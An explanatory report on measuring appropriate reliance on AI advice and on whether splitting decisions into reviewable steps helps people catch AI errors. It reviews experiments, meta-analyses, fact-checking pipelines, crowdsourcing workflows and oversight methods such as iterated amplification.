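# Splitting complex decisions into reviewable steps: does it improve reliance on AI?

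## What appropriate reliance on AI advice means and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Lenders, recruiters and hospitals use it, and the usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that they can override the system when it is wrong. In experiments, however, people often accept bad advice and reject good advice. Some researchers have therefore tried decomposition, which splits the decision into smaller questions that a person can check one at a time and whose answers combine into a final answer. They hope people will catch more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers. Testing this takes care, because several common measures can improve while people get no better at telling good advice from bad.

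An employee in a university's student support office might review a second-year student's grades, exams taken and passed, family background, tuition payments and debt. An AI system predicts that the student will graduate. The employee can accept that prediction or decide that the student is in danger of dropping out and should get extra support. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on this task, using data on Portuguese students that include whether each one graduated. The experiment uses a one-step workflow, in which the person judges the whole question and receives one recommendation. A multi-step transparent workflow would split the question into visible steps, perhaps the academic record and then the finances, and take the employee through them before the final decision.

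An employee who accepts a wrong prediction is over-relying on the AI, and a student who needed help goes without it. Rejecting a correct prediction is under-reliance, and the office gives support to someone who would have graduated without it. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

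Reliance in this sense is behaviour, and it's only loosely related to how much people say they trust a system. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between participants' trust questionnaire scores and how often they agreed with the AI.

The remaining term is complementarity, which means that team accuracy (the share of a person's final decisions that are correct when they have AI help) is higher than the accuracy of both the person alone and the AI alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker definition that requires only that the team be more accurate than the AI alone.

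### The measures, with a worked example

Most of the standard measures need to know what the person thought before the advice arrived. Researchers get this from an answer-first setup, in which the person records a decision, then sees the AI's advice, and may then revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two simplest measures:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions
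- Switch fraction = decisions the person switched to match the AI ÷ all decisions where the person and the AI first disagreed

Neither depends on who was right. For that, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces in full. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person should give way, and relative positive self-reliance (RSR) the cases where the person should hold firm:

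- RAIR = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the final answer is right ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right
- RSR = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the final answer is right ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that both ideally equal 1. The measures are still in use. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs at once, reports the agreement and switch fractions and measures of appropriateness such as RSR.

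Now suppose someone works through ten yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right on seven of them.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Final answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only the AI | 4 | 2 |
| Only the person | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

RAIR is 2/4 and RSR is 1/2, so both are 0.5. The team scores 60%, compared with 50% for the person alone and 70% for always following the AI. The agreement fraction is 0.7, because the final answer matches the AI's in five cases where the AI is right and two where it is wrong. The switch fraction is 0.5, because the person switches in three of the six disagreements.

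A person who flipped a coin in each disagreement to decide whether to switch to the AI's answer would be expected to have a RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 0.5. They would switch in half of the disagreements where the AI is right and half of those where it is wrong. On yes-or-no tasks, a person switches equally often for good and bad advice whenever RAIR and RSR add up to 1, and a sum above 1 means that they switch more often for good advice. The team's accuracy still rose from 50% to 60% because the AI was right in four of the six disagreements, so switching in half of each kind corrected more errors than it introduced.

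*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how ready they are to say yes. Write p for the person's accuracy alone and q for the AI's, and assume that they err independently. The model in that paper, restated with the measures above, then gives:

Team accuracy = p·q + p·(1 − q)·RSR + (1 − p)·q·RAIR

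The terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. Results can therefore disappoint because people take too little advice or because they take the wrong advice, and these problems need different remedies. An interface that makes people more willing to accept all advice will raise RAIR and lower RSR. Benk and Miller (2026) likewise argue that designers should examine how an interface shifts users' threshold for accepting evidence, since that threshold determines how users balance the two kinds of error.

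RAIR and RSR also have gaps. Both leave out the last case in the table, where the person and the AI made the same mistake, although a good workflow should help with such cases. They also require a first answer, which people in many real jobs never give. When a reviewer receives an AI output and passes or changes it, the natural measures are the catch rate (how often the reviewer corrects a wrong output) and the false-alarm rate (how often the reviewer overturns a correct one). In the example, counting final answers, the person catches one of the three AI errors (33%) and overturns two of the seven correct answers (29%), so they barely distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

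### Why team accuracy is not enough

A researcher who saw only the rise from 50% to 60% might conclude that the person had used the AI sensibly. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out how little such a rise can show. Consider people who cannot tell good advice from bad at all and who follow some share A of it. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, they will on average be right

A × 0.7 + (1 − A) × 0.3

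of the time. If they follow half of the advice they score 50%, if they follow 70% of it they score 58%, and if they follow everything they score 70%. So the person in the worked example, who ended up agreeing with the AI on seven cases in ten, did two points better than blind following at the same rate. As long as the AI beats chance, anything that gets people to follow more of its advice will tend to raise accuracy, and a more persuasive interface will look like a more helpful one.

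Schoeffer and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show that the same accuracy can result from very different reliance on AI. At baseline, people follow half of the advice and score 50%. One type of explanation reduces the share of advice they follow to 30%, and accuracy rises to 60%. Another type raises the share to 90%, and accuracy also rises to 60%. If the AI is 70% accurate, each result can occur in only one way. The people who follow 30% of the advice catch every AI error but also overturn 57% of its correct answers. The people who follow 90% catch no errors. Although team accuracy is the same, the two explanations should not be treated as interchangeable in a setting such as a hospital.

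Real experiments show the pattern too. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people received advice from an AI that was right about 67% of the time. With static explanations, participants followed 86% of the advice and scored 61.5%. The published breakdown implies that they caught about 13% of the AI's errors and overturned about 15% of its correct answers, which is slightly worse than choosing at random what to override. In another experiment in the same re-analysis, on explanations and fairness, participants with no explanation caught about half of the AI's errors and overturned a third of its correct answers. They had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but they barely beat their AI (59.5% against 57.1%). The AI gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so overturning a third of the correct answers nearly cancelled the gain from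 catching half of the errors.

For yes-or-no decisions there is a tidy identity behind this:

Team accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

with everything as a share of all decisions. To beat the AI, a person must override more wrong answers than right ones. The better the AI, the harder this gets, since wrong answers become scarce. With an AI at 90%, anyone who follows less than 80% of the advice is certain to do worse than the AI, however discerning they are.

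A person can also outscore the AI by luck. Someone who follows seven of ten recommendations at random, from an AI that is right on seven, has an 18.3% chance of doing so. A short test can therefore show complementarity even when the person can't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance in the aggregate, as following a larger share of the advice than the share that is correct. By that standard, the person in the worked example neither over-relied nor under-relied, because they followed 70% of the advice from an AI that was 70% accurate. Judged case by case, the same person over-relied twice, by accepting wrong answers, and under-relied twice, by rejecting right ones. This report uses both terms in the case-by-case sense because it is the useful one for asking whether people catch errors. Measuring only agreement with the AI has the same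 weakness as the aggregate definition. Across four medical studies with 330 clinicians, Campagner et al. (2026) found alignment with the AI as high as 81%, while appropriate reliance varied.

### What single recommendations achieve on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experimental studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did modestly worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with a Hedges' g (a difference expressed in standard deviations) of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64. Combining the two brought gains when people outperformed the AI and losses when the AI outperformed people. There were also losses on decision tasks and significantly larger gains on content-creation tasks.

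Most of those experiments used older, non-generative systems. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. The results were much the same. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate is based on far fewer effect sizes (171, from 54 experiments) because few researchers measure the AI by itself. Removing outliers shrinks that estimate to −0.20.

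AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent from a different model family found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose extraction it checked. This is somewhat reassuring, though the researchers don't regard it as establishing accuracy. The agreement with the 2024 result is probably the better reason to believe the general findings.

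Two secondary findings are relevant to decomposition. Human-AI combinations did better, relative to both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the person or the AI alone (p = 0.031), when the two divided some of the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Crowdworkers, who are the participants in many experiments on reliance, gained less from AI than other people did. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

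Neither meta-analysis measures reliance directly. But when an AI gives yes-or-no advice and the team is less accurate than the AI, the identity above implies that people overrode more correct answers than wrong ones. It doesn't determine how many of the AI's errors they caught. A workflow that doubled the share of errors people caught could still leave the team less accurate than the AI on average if it also doubled the share of correct answers they overrode.

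### Answering first is a different intervention from splitting the task

Calculating RAIR and RSR requires a person's first answer, so experimenters often ask for one before showing the advice. Asking may itself change how people treat the advice, and some designers ask for that reason. Requiring a first answer is one of the cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that interrupt automatic acceptance and push the person to think.

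Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test of the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They compared three forcing designs (a delay before the advice, advice only on request, and answering first) with a baseline without AI and two simple designs that offered explanations. They expected the forcing designs to help most when the AI's top prediction was wrong, and people to like the effective designs less. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, answering first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and it lowered people's reported trust.

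Later results are less encouraging. The most direct recent test is the student-records experiment by Spillner and colleagues. They call answering before seeing the AI's prediction a "2-step setup", but both steps concern the same undivided question. Each of the 298 participants who finished judged 15 students, with an AI that was wrong about four of them. About half saw the prediction immediately, and the rest answered first. About half of each group also saw an explanation. Answering first significantly increased over-reliance (β = 0.46, p = .001). If the model was coded in the usual way, that means about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction. Explanations did not significantly affect over-reliance.

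The answer-first group scored 67% before the advice, and participants overall finished at 73%, the same as the AI. Agreement with the AI across all cases rose only marginally (β = 0.18, p = .06), which suggests that much of the extra agreement fell on the wrong predictions, but it's hard to be sure because Spillner and colleagues did not report under-reliance separately. The scenario was also imaginary, nothing was at stake, and the AI was wrong about the same four students for every participant, which are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. These limitations don't explain its direction very well, because indifferent participants who had already answered would, if anything, have stuck with their first choice.

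*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant in which people answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their answer. The task was to say whether two photographs showed the same man, and the AI was right 92.5% of the time. The 86 participants also did the task with the advice on screen from the start, and with no advice. Both ways of showing the advice helped, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them.

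In a study by Kokje and colleagues, whether answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance depends on whether one counts the mistakes that the person and the AI shared. People accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all cases when they saw it from the start and 0.9% when they answered first. But in another 1.92% of cases, the person's first answer matched the AI's mistake, so no contradiction appeared and the error stood. Counting those, final decisions agreed with a wrong prediction in 2.82% of cases, more than when the advice was visible from the start. People corrected about 72% of the AI's errors when they saw the advice from the start and 62% when they answered first, though these rates are rough because each participant met only three wrong predictions per condition. False alarms fell from about 6% to 4% when people answered first.

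Other findings are mixed. In an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues on classifying everyday images, which Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed, answering first brought how often people followed the AI closer to the ideal but lowered accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists agreed less with the AI when they answered first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. On this evidence, answering first does not reliably reduce over-reliance and may increase it.

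Participants in these experiments answered one whole question, saw one recommendation, and answered the same question again, so none of the experiments split a decision into steps. Decomposition, as in the fact-checking experiment of He and colleagues, changes the questions themselves, and it can be used whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. If people in a split workflow answer each step before seeing the AI's answer, and people in a one-step workflow see the advice immediately, a difference between the groups could come from the splitting or from answering first. A fair test of splitting has to keep the order of answering the same in both groups.

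## How a decision is split into steps that a person can review

A workflow that splits a decision has five parts. A person or a system divides the question into steps. A person or an AI system answers each step. An interface shows the steps, often with evidence for each one. The user judges either every step or only the result. A person or a program combines the answers into one. Designers choose each part separately, so two systems that both show their steps can give their users very different jobs.

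### ProgramFC and the trade-agreement claim

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProgramFC, a method for checking claims that need several pieces of evidence. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) later used ProgramFC as the AI system in an experiment comparing one-step and multi-step workflows.

One claim in that experiment was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is a treaty created to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a party to it. Participants had to decide whether the whole claim was true.

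ProgramFC begins with a language model that turns the claim into a short program. Pan and colleagues used Codex, a model trained on computer code, and put 20 example claims with their programs in its prompt. The experiment used GPT-3.5 instead. With the wording slightly shortened, the trade-agreement claim becomes:

```
fact_1 = Verify("The GATS is a treaty.")
fact_2 = Verify("The GATS was created to extend the multilateral trading system to services.")
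fact_3 = Verify("All members of the WTO are parties to the GATS.")
label  = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2 and fact_3)
```

For each sub-fact, the search algorithm BM25 retrieves three Wikipedia documents, ranking them by how often the sub-fact's words appear in them. A second language model, flan-t5-xl, reads the documents and returns True or False. Here it returned True for all three sub-facts. The last line combines these verdicts using only logic, without a language model, and gave True, which was correct. Anyone who disagrees with the final answer must disagree with one of the three verdicts or with how the first model divided the claim.

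He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency in this display. The sub-facts and the AI's verdict on each provide global transparency, a view of the system's overall logic. The documents behind a sub-fact provide local transparency, the evidence for that one step. Someone who sees only the list learns that the system treated all WTO members as parties to the GATS, but can't tell whether they are. They can check this in the documents if the documents contain the answer. For two of the ten claims in the experiment, the documents did not settle one of the sub-facts, and participants could answer "Uncertain" on a step.

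A final verdict can be wrong because a step was answered wrongly or because the set of steps, called a program, was wrong. Pan and colleagues had annotators examine 300 claims that ProgramFC got wrong. For claims that needed two links of reasoning, 71% of the programs were correct and the errors were in the answers. For claims that needed four, 77% of the programs were faulty, mostly in their structure.

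A person who answers the steps as given can correct a wrong verdict but can't add a missing step. If the model had left out the sub-fact about WTO members, a careful reviewer could have confirmed the other two and approved a claim that nobody had fully checked. Participants in the experiment didn't face this problem, because the researchers kept only claims that the model had divided correctly.

Splitting can also make the AI more accurate. Pan and colleagues gave a FLAN-T5 model the right evidence and compared its direct verdicts with those it reached by following a single program, or list of steps. On a 100-point scale that averages performance on true and false claims, the program raised the score from 58.1 to 65.7 for four-link claims but only from 73.7 to 74.1 for two-link claims. The benefit was greatest for small models, so today's much stronger models may gain less. Taking a majority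 vote across five different programs helped a little more, but the answer is harder to review because no single list of steps accounts for it.

### Who divides the question

The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between steps that human designers write in advance and those a language model helps to write. A fixed list lets designers include checks for known weaknesses, such as verifying an earlier answer, but it can't adapt to each case. A university could probably use the same list for every student, covering grades, then finances, then family background, but fact-checkers need a new list for each claim.

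When a model writes the steps, it can write them all at the start or one at a time. ProgramFC writes the whole program before running any of it, so a reviewer could in principle correct the plan first. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that writes one question, gets the answer, and uses it to write the next. It sends each question to a suitable component, which may be another prompt, a further round of splitting, or a search engine. The system can therefore respond to what it finds, but a person has no complete plan to approve beforehand.

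Some claims are also harder to divide than others. The trade-agreement claim states all three sub-facts, so a reviewer can check the list against the sentence for anything missing. Checking the claim that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop requires knowing when he lived and when the laptop was invented, but the claim mentions neither. Pan and colleagues found that Codex struggled to write correct programs for claims like this. Newer models probably do better, but reviewers still have to work out which steps the claim needs before they can notice that one is missing.

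### Four roles for the person

In the simplest role, a person reads the AI's steps as an explanation of a recommendation it has already made. In one version of the experiment by He and colleagues, participants first judged the whole claim from the documents. They then saw the AI's final verdict, its sub-facts and its answer to each, and could change their minds.

In another version, participants answered each step before seeing the AI's answer. They read the three documents for the first sub-fact, chose True, False or Uncertain, and did the same for the other two. They then saw the AI's final verdict, with its answers to the steps next to their own. Overall, this workflow did not improve accuracy or appropriate reliance compared with the one-step workflow. Every group gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the order of answering can't explain that result. The one-step group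 also had the same documents, on a single page.

The two roles encourage people to reason in different directions. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots who may have to divert a flight, contrasts backward reasoning, which starts from the system's recommendation, with forward reasoning, in which pilots work towards their own option. Support built around recommendations discouraged pilots from thinking beyond the system's limits, but recommendations were useful when pilots already favoured an option that the advice could confirm or challenge. Continuous support during the flight encouraged forward reasoning, though pilots tended to return to backward reasoning after an abnormal situation interrupted normal flight.

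A person can also edit or approve each step the AI proposes. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools that work this way. Stepwise shows each step of an analysis with the AI's assumptions, which the user can edit, and the code for that step. Phasewise covers the whole analysis in three phases: assumptions, then a plan, then code. If the AI assumed that blank cells in a sales column meant zero, a Phasewise user could correct that before moving on to the plan. Because the AI goes first in both tools, researchers studying them have to rely on catch rates and false-alarm rates.

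Finally, a person can answer only selected steps. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests a form of subtask delegation in which GPT-5-mini splits the question into steps, proposes an answer to each and rates its confidence in that answer. Steps rated below 0.8 go to a person, who can also look at the other steps and override their answers. GPT-5-mini then writes a final answer from the human and AI answers. This saves the person effort, but a mistake that the model is confident about can go uncorrected unless the person chooses to look at that step.

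### What varies from task to task

In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) classify decision tasks by how much distinct information they require, how many steps they take, and whether the information or the steps change over time. Two tasks with the same number of steps can still be very different to review. Salimzadeh and colleagues examined 127 articles on human-AI decision-making and found little evidence that researchers had considered such differences when designing their experiments.

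Steps differ in whether they depend on each other. A reviewer can check the three sub-facts about the GATS in any order. Pan and colleagues give an example where the order matters, the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. ProgramFC has to find the director's name, Christopher Nolan, before it can check where he was born. If it found the wrong name, it would look up the wrong person in the next step. The documents might fully support the verdict on that person, so a reviewer who checked only that step would find nothing wrong. Once the name is corrected, the system has to search again because the documents for the next step are no longer useful. Searching in stages does help the AI find evidence, since Nolan's name doesn't appear in the original claim. On four-link claims, it improved the share of relevant paragraphs found by 37.1%.

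Tasks also differ in whether one false step settles the answer. It does for the GATS claim, because the program joins the sub-facts with "and". Suppose that the AI judges each of three sub-facts correctly 90% of the time and that its errors are independent. It gets a true claim right only if all three verdicts are correct:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

If exactly one sub-fact is false, the AI gets the claim wrong only by missing the false one and accepting both of the others:

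0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8%

The system is right about 92% of the time. Systems like it reject true claims far more often than they accept claims with one false part.

The reviewer's job is different for each of these errors. When the AI wrongly accepts a claim, every sub-fact is marked True, and the reviewer has to find the one that shouldn't be. This happened in the experiment with a claim about a species of moth. When the AI wrongly rejects a claim, the errors are all among the sub-facts marked False, so they are easier to find, but the reviewer has to correct all of them to change the final verdict. For a claim about the hotel company Belmond, the AI got two sub-facts wrong, so correcting only one would have left the final verdict at False.

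If a claim joins its parts with "or", the pattern is reversed, because one true part makes the whole claim true. Many decisions follow neither rule. For example, when predicting whether a student will graduate, secure finances might partly make up for poor grades. No single step then determines the prediction, and correcting one step may not change it.

Who combines the answers also matters. ProgramFC combined its verdicts by logic, but participants in the experiment made the final decision themselves, so someone could mark a sub-fact False and still call the whole claim True. In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini writes the final answer, so a person who answers a step correctly can't be sure that the model will use their answer properly. A fixed logical rule avoids both problems, but it carries any mistake in the list of steps through to the final answer. A person making the final decision could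 notice the mistake and override the result.

### From crowdsourcing to language models

Researchers split tasks this way for human workers well before they did so for language models. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent text to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. They found that roughly 30% of the work on open-ended tasks was poor. One worker corrected a single spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors. Others did more than the task called for and created new problems.

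The Find-Fix-Verify workflow splits an editing task into three steps. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that could be shorter. If at least 20% of them mark the same passage, five workers rewrite it. Another five then vote on which rewrites to discard for bad grammar or changed meaning, and nobody votes on their own work. Finding and fixing are separate steps because workers who did both would tend to choose the easiest problem. Once the problems are marked, the software can direct workers to the harder ones.

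The Verify stage gave an early measure of how well people review small pieces of work. Of 126 suggested edits, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters discarded 19 of those (51%), along with 15 of the 89 grammatical edits (17%). They could clearly tell good edits from bad, but they let about half of the bad ones through. Some mistakes appeared only when the software combined the edits. In one sentence, one worker cut a parenthetical remark while another cut the main phrase, and the two edits didn't fit together.

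In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) applied the same idea to language models, citing crowdsourcing as their inspiration. Each step in a chain is a separate call to a model, and the output of one step becomes input for the next. One example chain turns blunt feedback on a presentation into friendly advice. The first step lists the problems, the second suggests improvements for each, and the third writes a paragraph. A flow chart shows the steps, and users can edit the text that passes between them.

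Twenty people used both the chains and an ordinary prompt box that ran the same model. They produced better results with the chains about 82% of the time, and they rated the chains as more transparent and easier to control. But the tasks were writing feedback and making French flashcards, which don't have a single right answer. The study therefore can't show whether people followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice more reliably with the chains.

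*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compared 68 papers on crowdsourcing workflows with 39 on language-model chains. Both kinds of workflow divide tasks, generate answers, evaluate them and merge the results, and an early error in either can spread to later steps. The papers on chains less often gave the user an explicit role, and they less often included steps for evaluating or improving earlier work, like the checking that Find-Fix-Verify relied on.

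In current systems, a language model often writes the steps and answers most of them, as in subtask delegation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a framework in which AI agents divide up their goals and assign the parts to other agents or to people, with clear rules about who has authority and who is responsible. They argue that existing methods rely on simple heuristics and can't handle unexpected failures reliably. In a system of this kind, an AI agent could choose which steps people check, a choice that human designers made in Soylent.

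## The case for reviewing an AI's answer step by step

Someone who sees the three sub-facts behind the trade-agreement claim can check them one at a time against the documents, while someone who sees only the AI's verdict that the claim is true has to redo the whole task to find out whether to believe it. He and colleagues built their multi-step workflow on this idea. They reasoned that people who follow the same steps as the AI can verify its intermediate answers and use what they find to decide how far to rely on the final one.

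Supporters of step-by-step review expect a small question to be easier to check than a large one. They also expect that a reviewer can find an error and correct that step without changing the others, and that a person who has already worked through the steps can compare the AI's advice with their own conclusions. All of this assumes that the displayed steps are faithful, meaning that they determined the AI's answer.

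### Splitting an estimate into parts

Psychologists and forecasters were studying the value of splitting a question into smaller ones long before AI advice was common. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as how much tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions whose answers gave the total by simple arithmetic. For packs of Polaroid colour film, for example, this second group estimated the population, the size of an average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour.

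Armstrong and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an estimate five times too high and one five times too low both score 5. Across 13 comparisons, students given the smaller questions did significantly better nine times and worse only once. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates built from parts. Splitting the question barely improved estimates of the number of American families, where the typical direct estimate was already within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

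A larger experiment found a narrower benefit. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities directly or in parts. Splitting the estimate reduced the typical error for five of the six very large quantities. For the number of car accidents in a year, the error fell from a factor of 93 to 1.9. But splitting increased the error for three of the four smaller quantities. For annual immigration from Argentina, it rose from a factor of 5 to 47.

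Splitting improved estimates of the large quantities by a median factor of about four, calculated by dividing one error ratio by the other. By the same calculation, it made the errors on the smaller quantities about 1.5 times as large. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as approximately 20-fold because they subtracted one ratio from the other instead.

They argue that splitting helps only if people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, and if their errors on the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. For example, two parts that are each 20% too high multiply to a total that is 44% too high. World wheat production met these conditions, and splitting cut the typical error from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7. But in the Argentine case, people disagreed as much about each part as about the total, and the typical estimate of one part, the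 US population, was wrong by a factor of about two. A later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, likewise recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target. *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (Mosleh and Bier, 1992) argues that how far a problem is split and how the parts are recombined can both change the result significantly.

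These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI review, because participants produced their own answers instead of checking an AI's. But the conditions for success are probably the same. Splitting an AI's answer should help reviewers who can judge the parts better than the whole, and there is little reason to expect it to help other reviewers.

One result casts doubt on the idea that working through the steps gives people a firm position of their own. In the 1994 experiment, participants who estimated the parts expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 9% were. Those who estimated directly expected 39%, and 11% were. Estimating the parts made people slightly less overconfident, but their lower confidence could also make them quicker to defer to an AI, whether or not the AI is right.

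### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

Research on job interviews supports a related practice, in which a person scores several aspects of a case before forming an overall opinion. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony argue in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) that interviewers form an impression quickly, ask questions that tend to confirm it, and revise it slowly. In 1956, Kahneman replaced the Israeli Army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the interviewers' intuitive ratings. An intuitive overall rating was still useful if interviewers gave it after the six scores, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

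Kahneman and his co-authors recommend the same approach for business decisions such as acquisitions. Decision-makers agree in advance on a handful of assessments, score each on its own evidence, and discuss the overall decision only after scoring them all. The article cites dozens of studies of structured interviews but no controlled test of this broader method. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted it said it had led them to better decisions on several investments. This is weak evidence, and Kahneman and his co-authors acknowledge that the quantitative effects will take years to assess.

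When people review an AI's answer step by step, the most important detail is probably whether they see its verdict before or after they judge the steps. A verdict shown from the start can become the first impression that Kahneman wanted interviewers to put off, and it may influence how the reviewer judges every step. The interview research therefore fits workflows in which people answer the steps before they see the AI's verdict. It offers much less support for showing steps to explain a verdict that people have already seen.

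### Using smaller questions to supervise AI

AI researchers took up decomposition to solve a different problem. They wanted to supervise systems on tasks too large or difficult for a person to judge directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification. For example, a person comparing two transit system designs would ask copies of an AI model smaller questions about the designs' costs, usefulness and risks, then combine the answers into a judgement. The model would then learn to produce that judgement directly. Copies of the improved model could help the person with harder questions, and the cycle would repeat.

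The splitting can be inefficient, as long as a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, because the model then has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person, so, as they acknowledge, the experiments cannot show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The trained model may also solve a problem in a completely different way from the steps used in training. Amplification is an argument that small questions can make supervision possible, but it doesn't necessarily give the eventual user any steps to check.

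The research organisation Ought (2020) tested the human side of the argument without any machine learning. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the first expert's argument. Each judge saw one step, without the other steps or the full review, and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

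With settings that prioritized rejecting false claims, this process rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and the results changed a lot with the settings. With another choice, it accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

In eight of those nine failures, the judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. Another common problem was that the step was still complicated after splitting. Short quotations also removed context. For example, one false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The evidence that they were adults was spread through the review, so the second expert couldn't rebut the claim with a short extract.

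Ought's experiment also can't show that judging steps is better than judging a whole argument, because no group judged a complete argument with subclaims at once. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Accuracy was 65% when judges saw quotations supporting the claim directly and 69% when the argument also had subclaims, but Ought could not tell whether that difference was real.

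In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used decomposition to train versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. A program divided each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People could write or rate a summary at any level by reading only the text it summarised, rather than the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each item of data would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had needed to read the full book.

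Wu and colleagues also point out that a reviewer can trace an isolated fact back to the original text. One of their models, summarising Barack Obama's memoir, abruptly introduced a woman called Laura with aggressive breast cancer. A reviewer who doubted this could trace it through the shorter summaries to a passage in the book. An omission is harder to find this way because there is no sentence to trace. That is a serious limitation here, since the summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. Only about 5% of books got a summary that matched human quality.

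Later work on helping people supervise AI has had mixed results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) summarise two other approaches in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI critic outperformed individual people at finding flaws, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Debates between AI systems helped human judges only when the debaters had information that the judges didn't.

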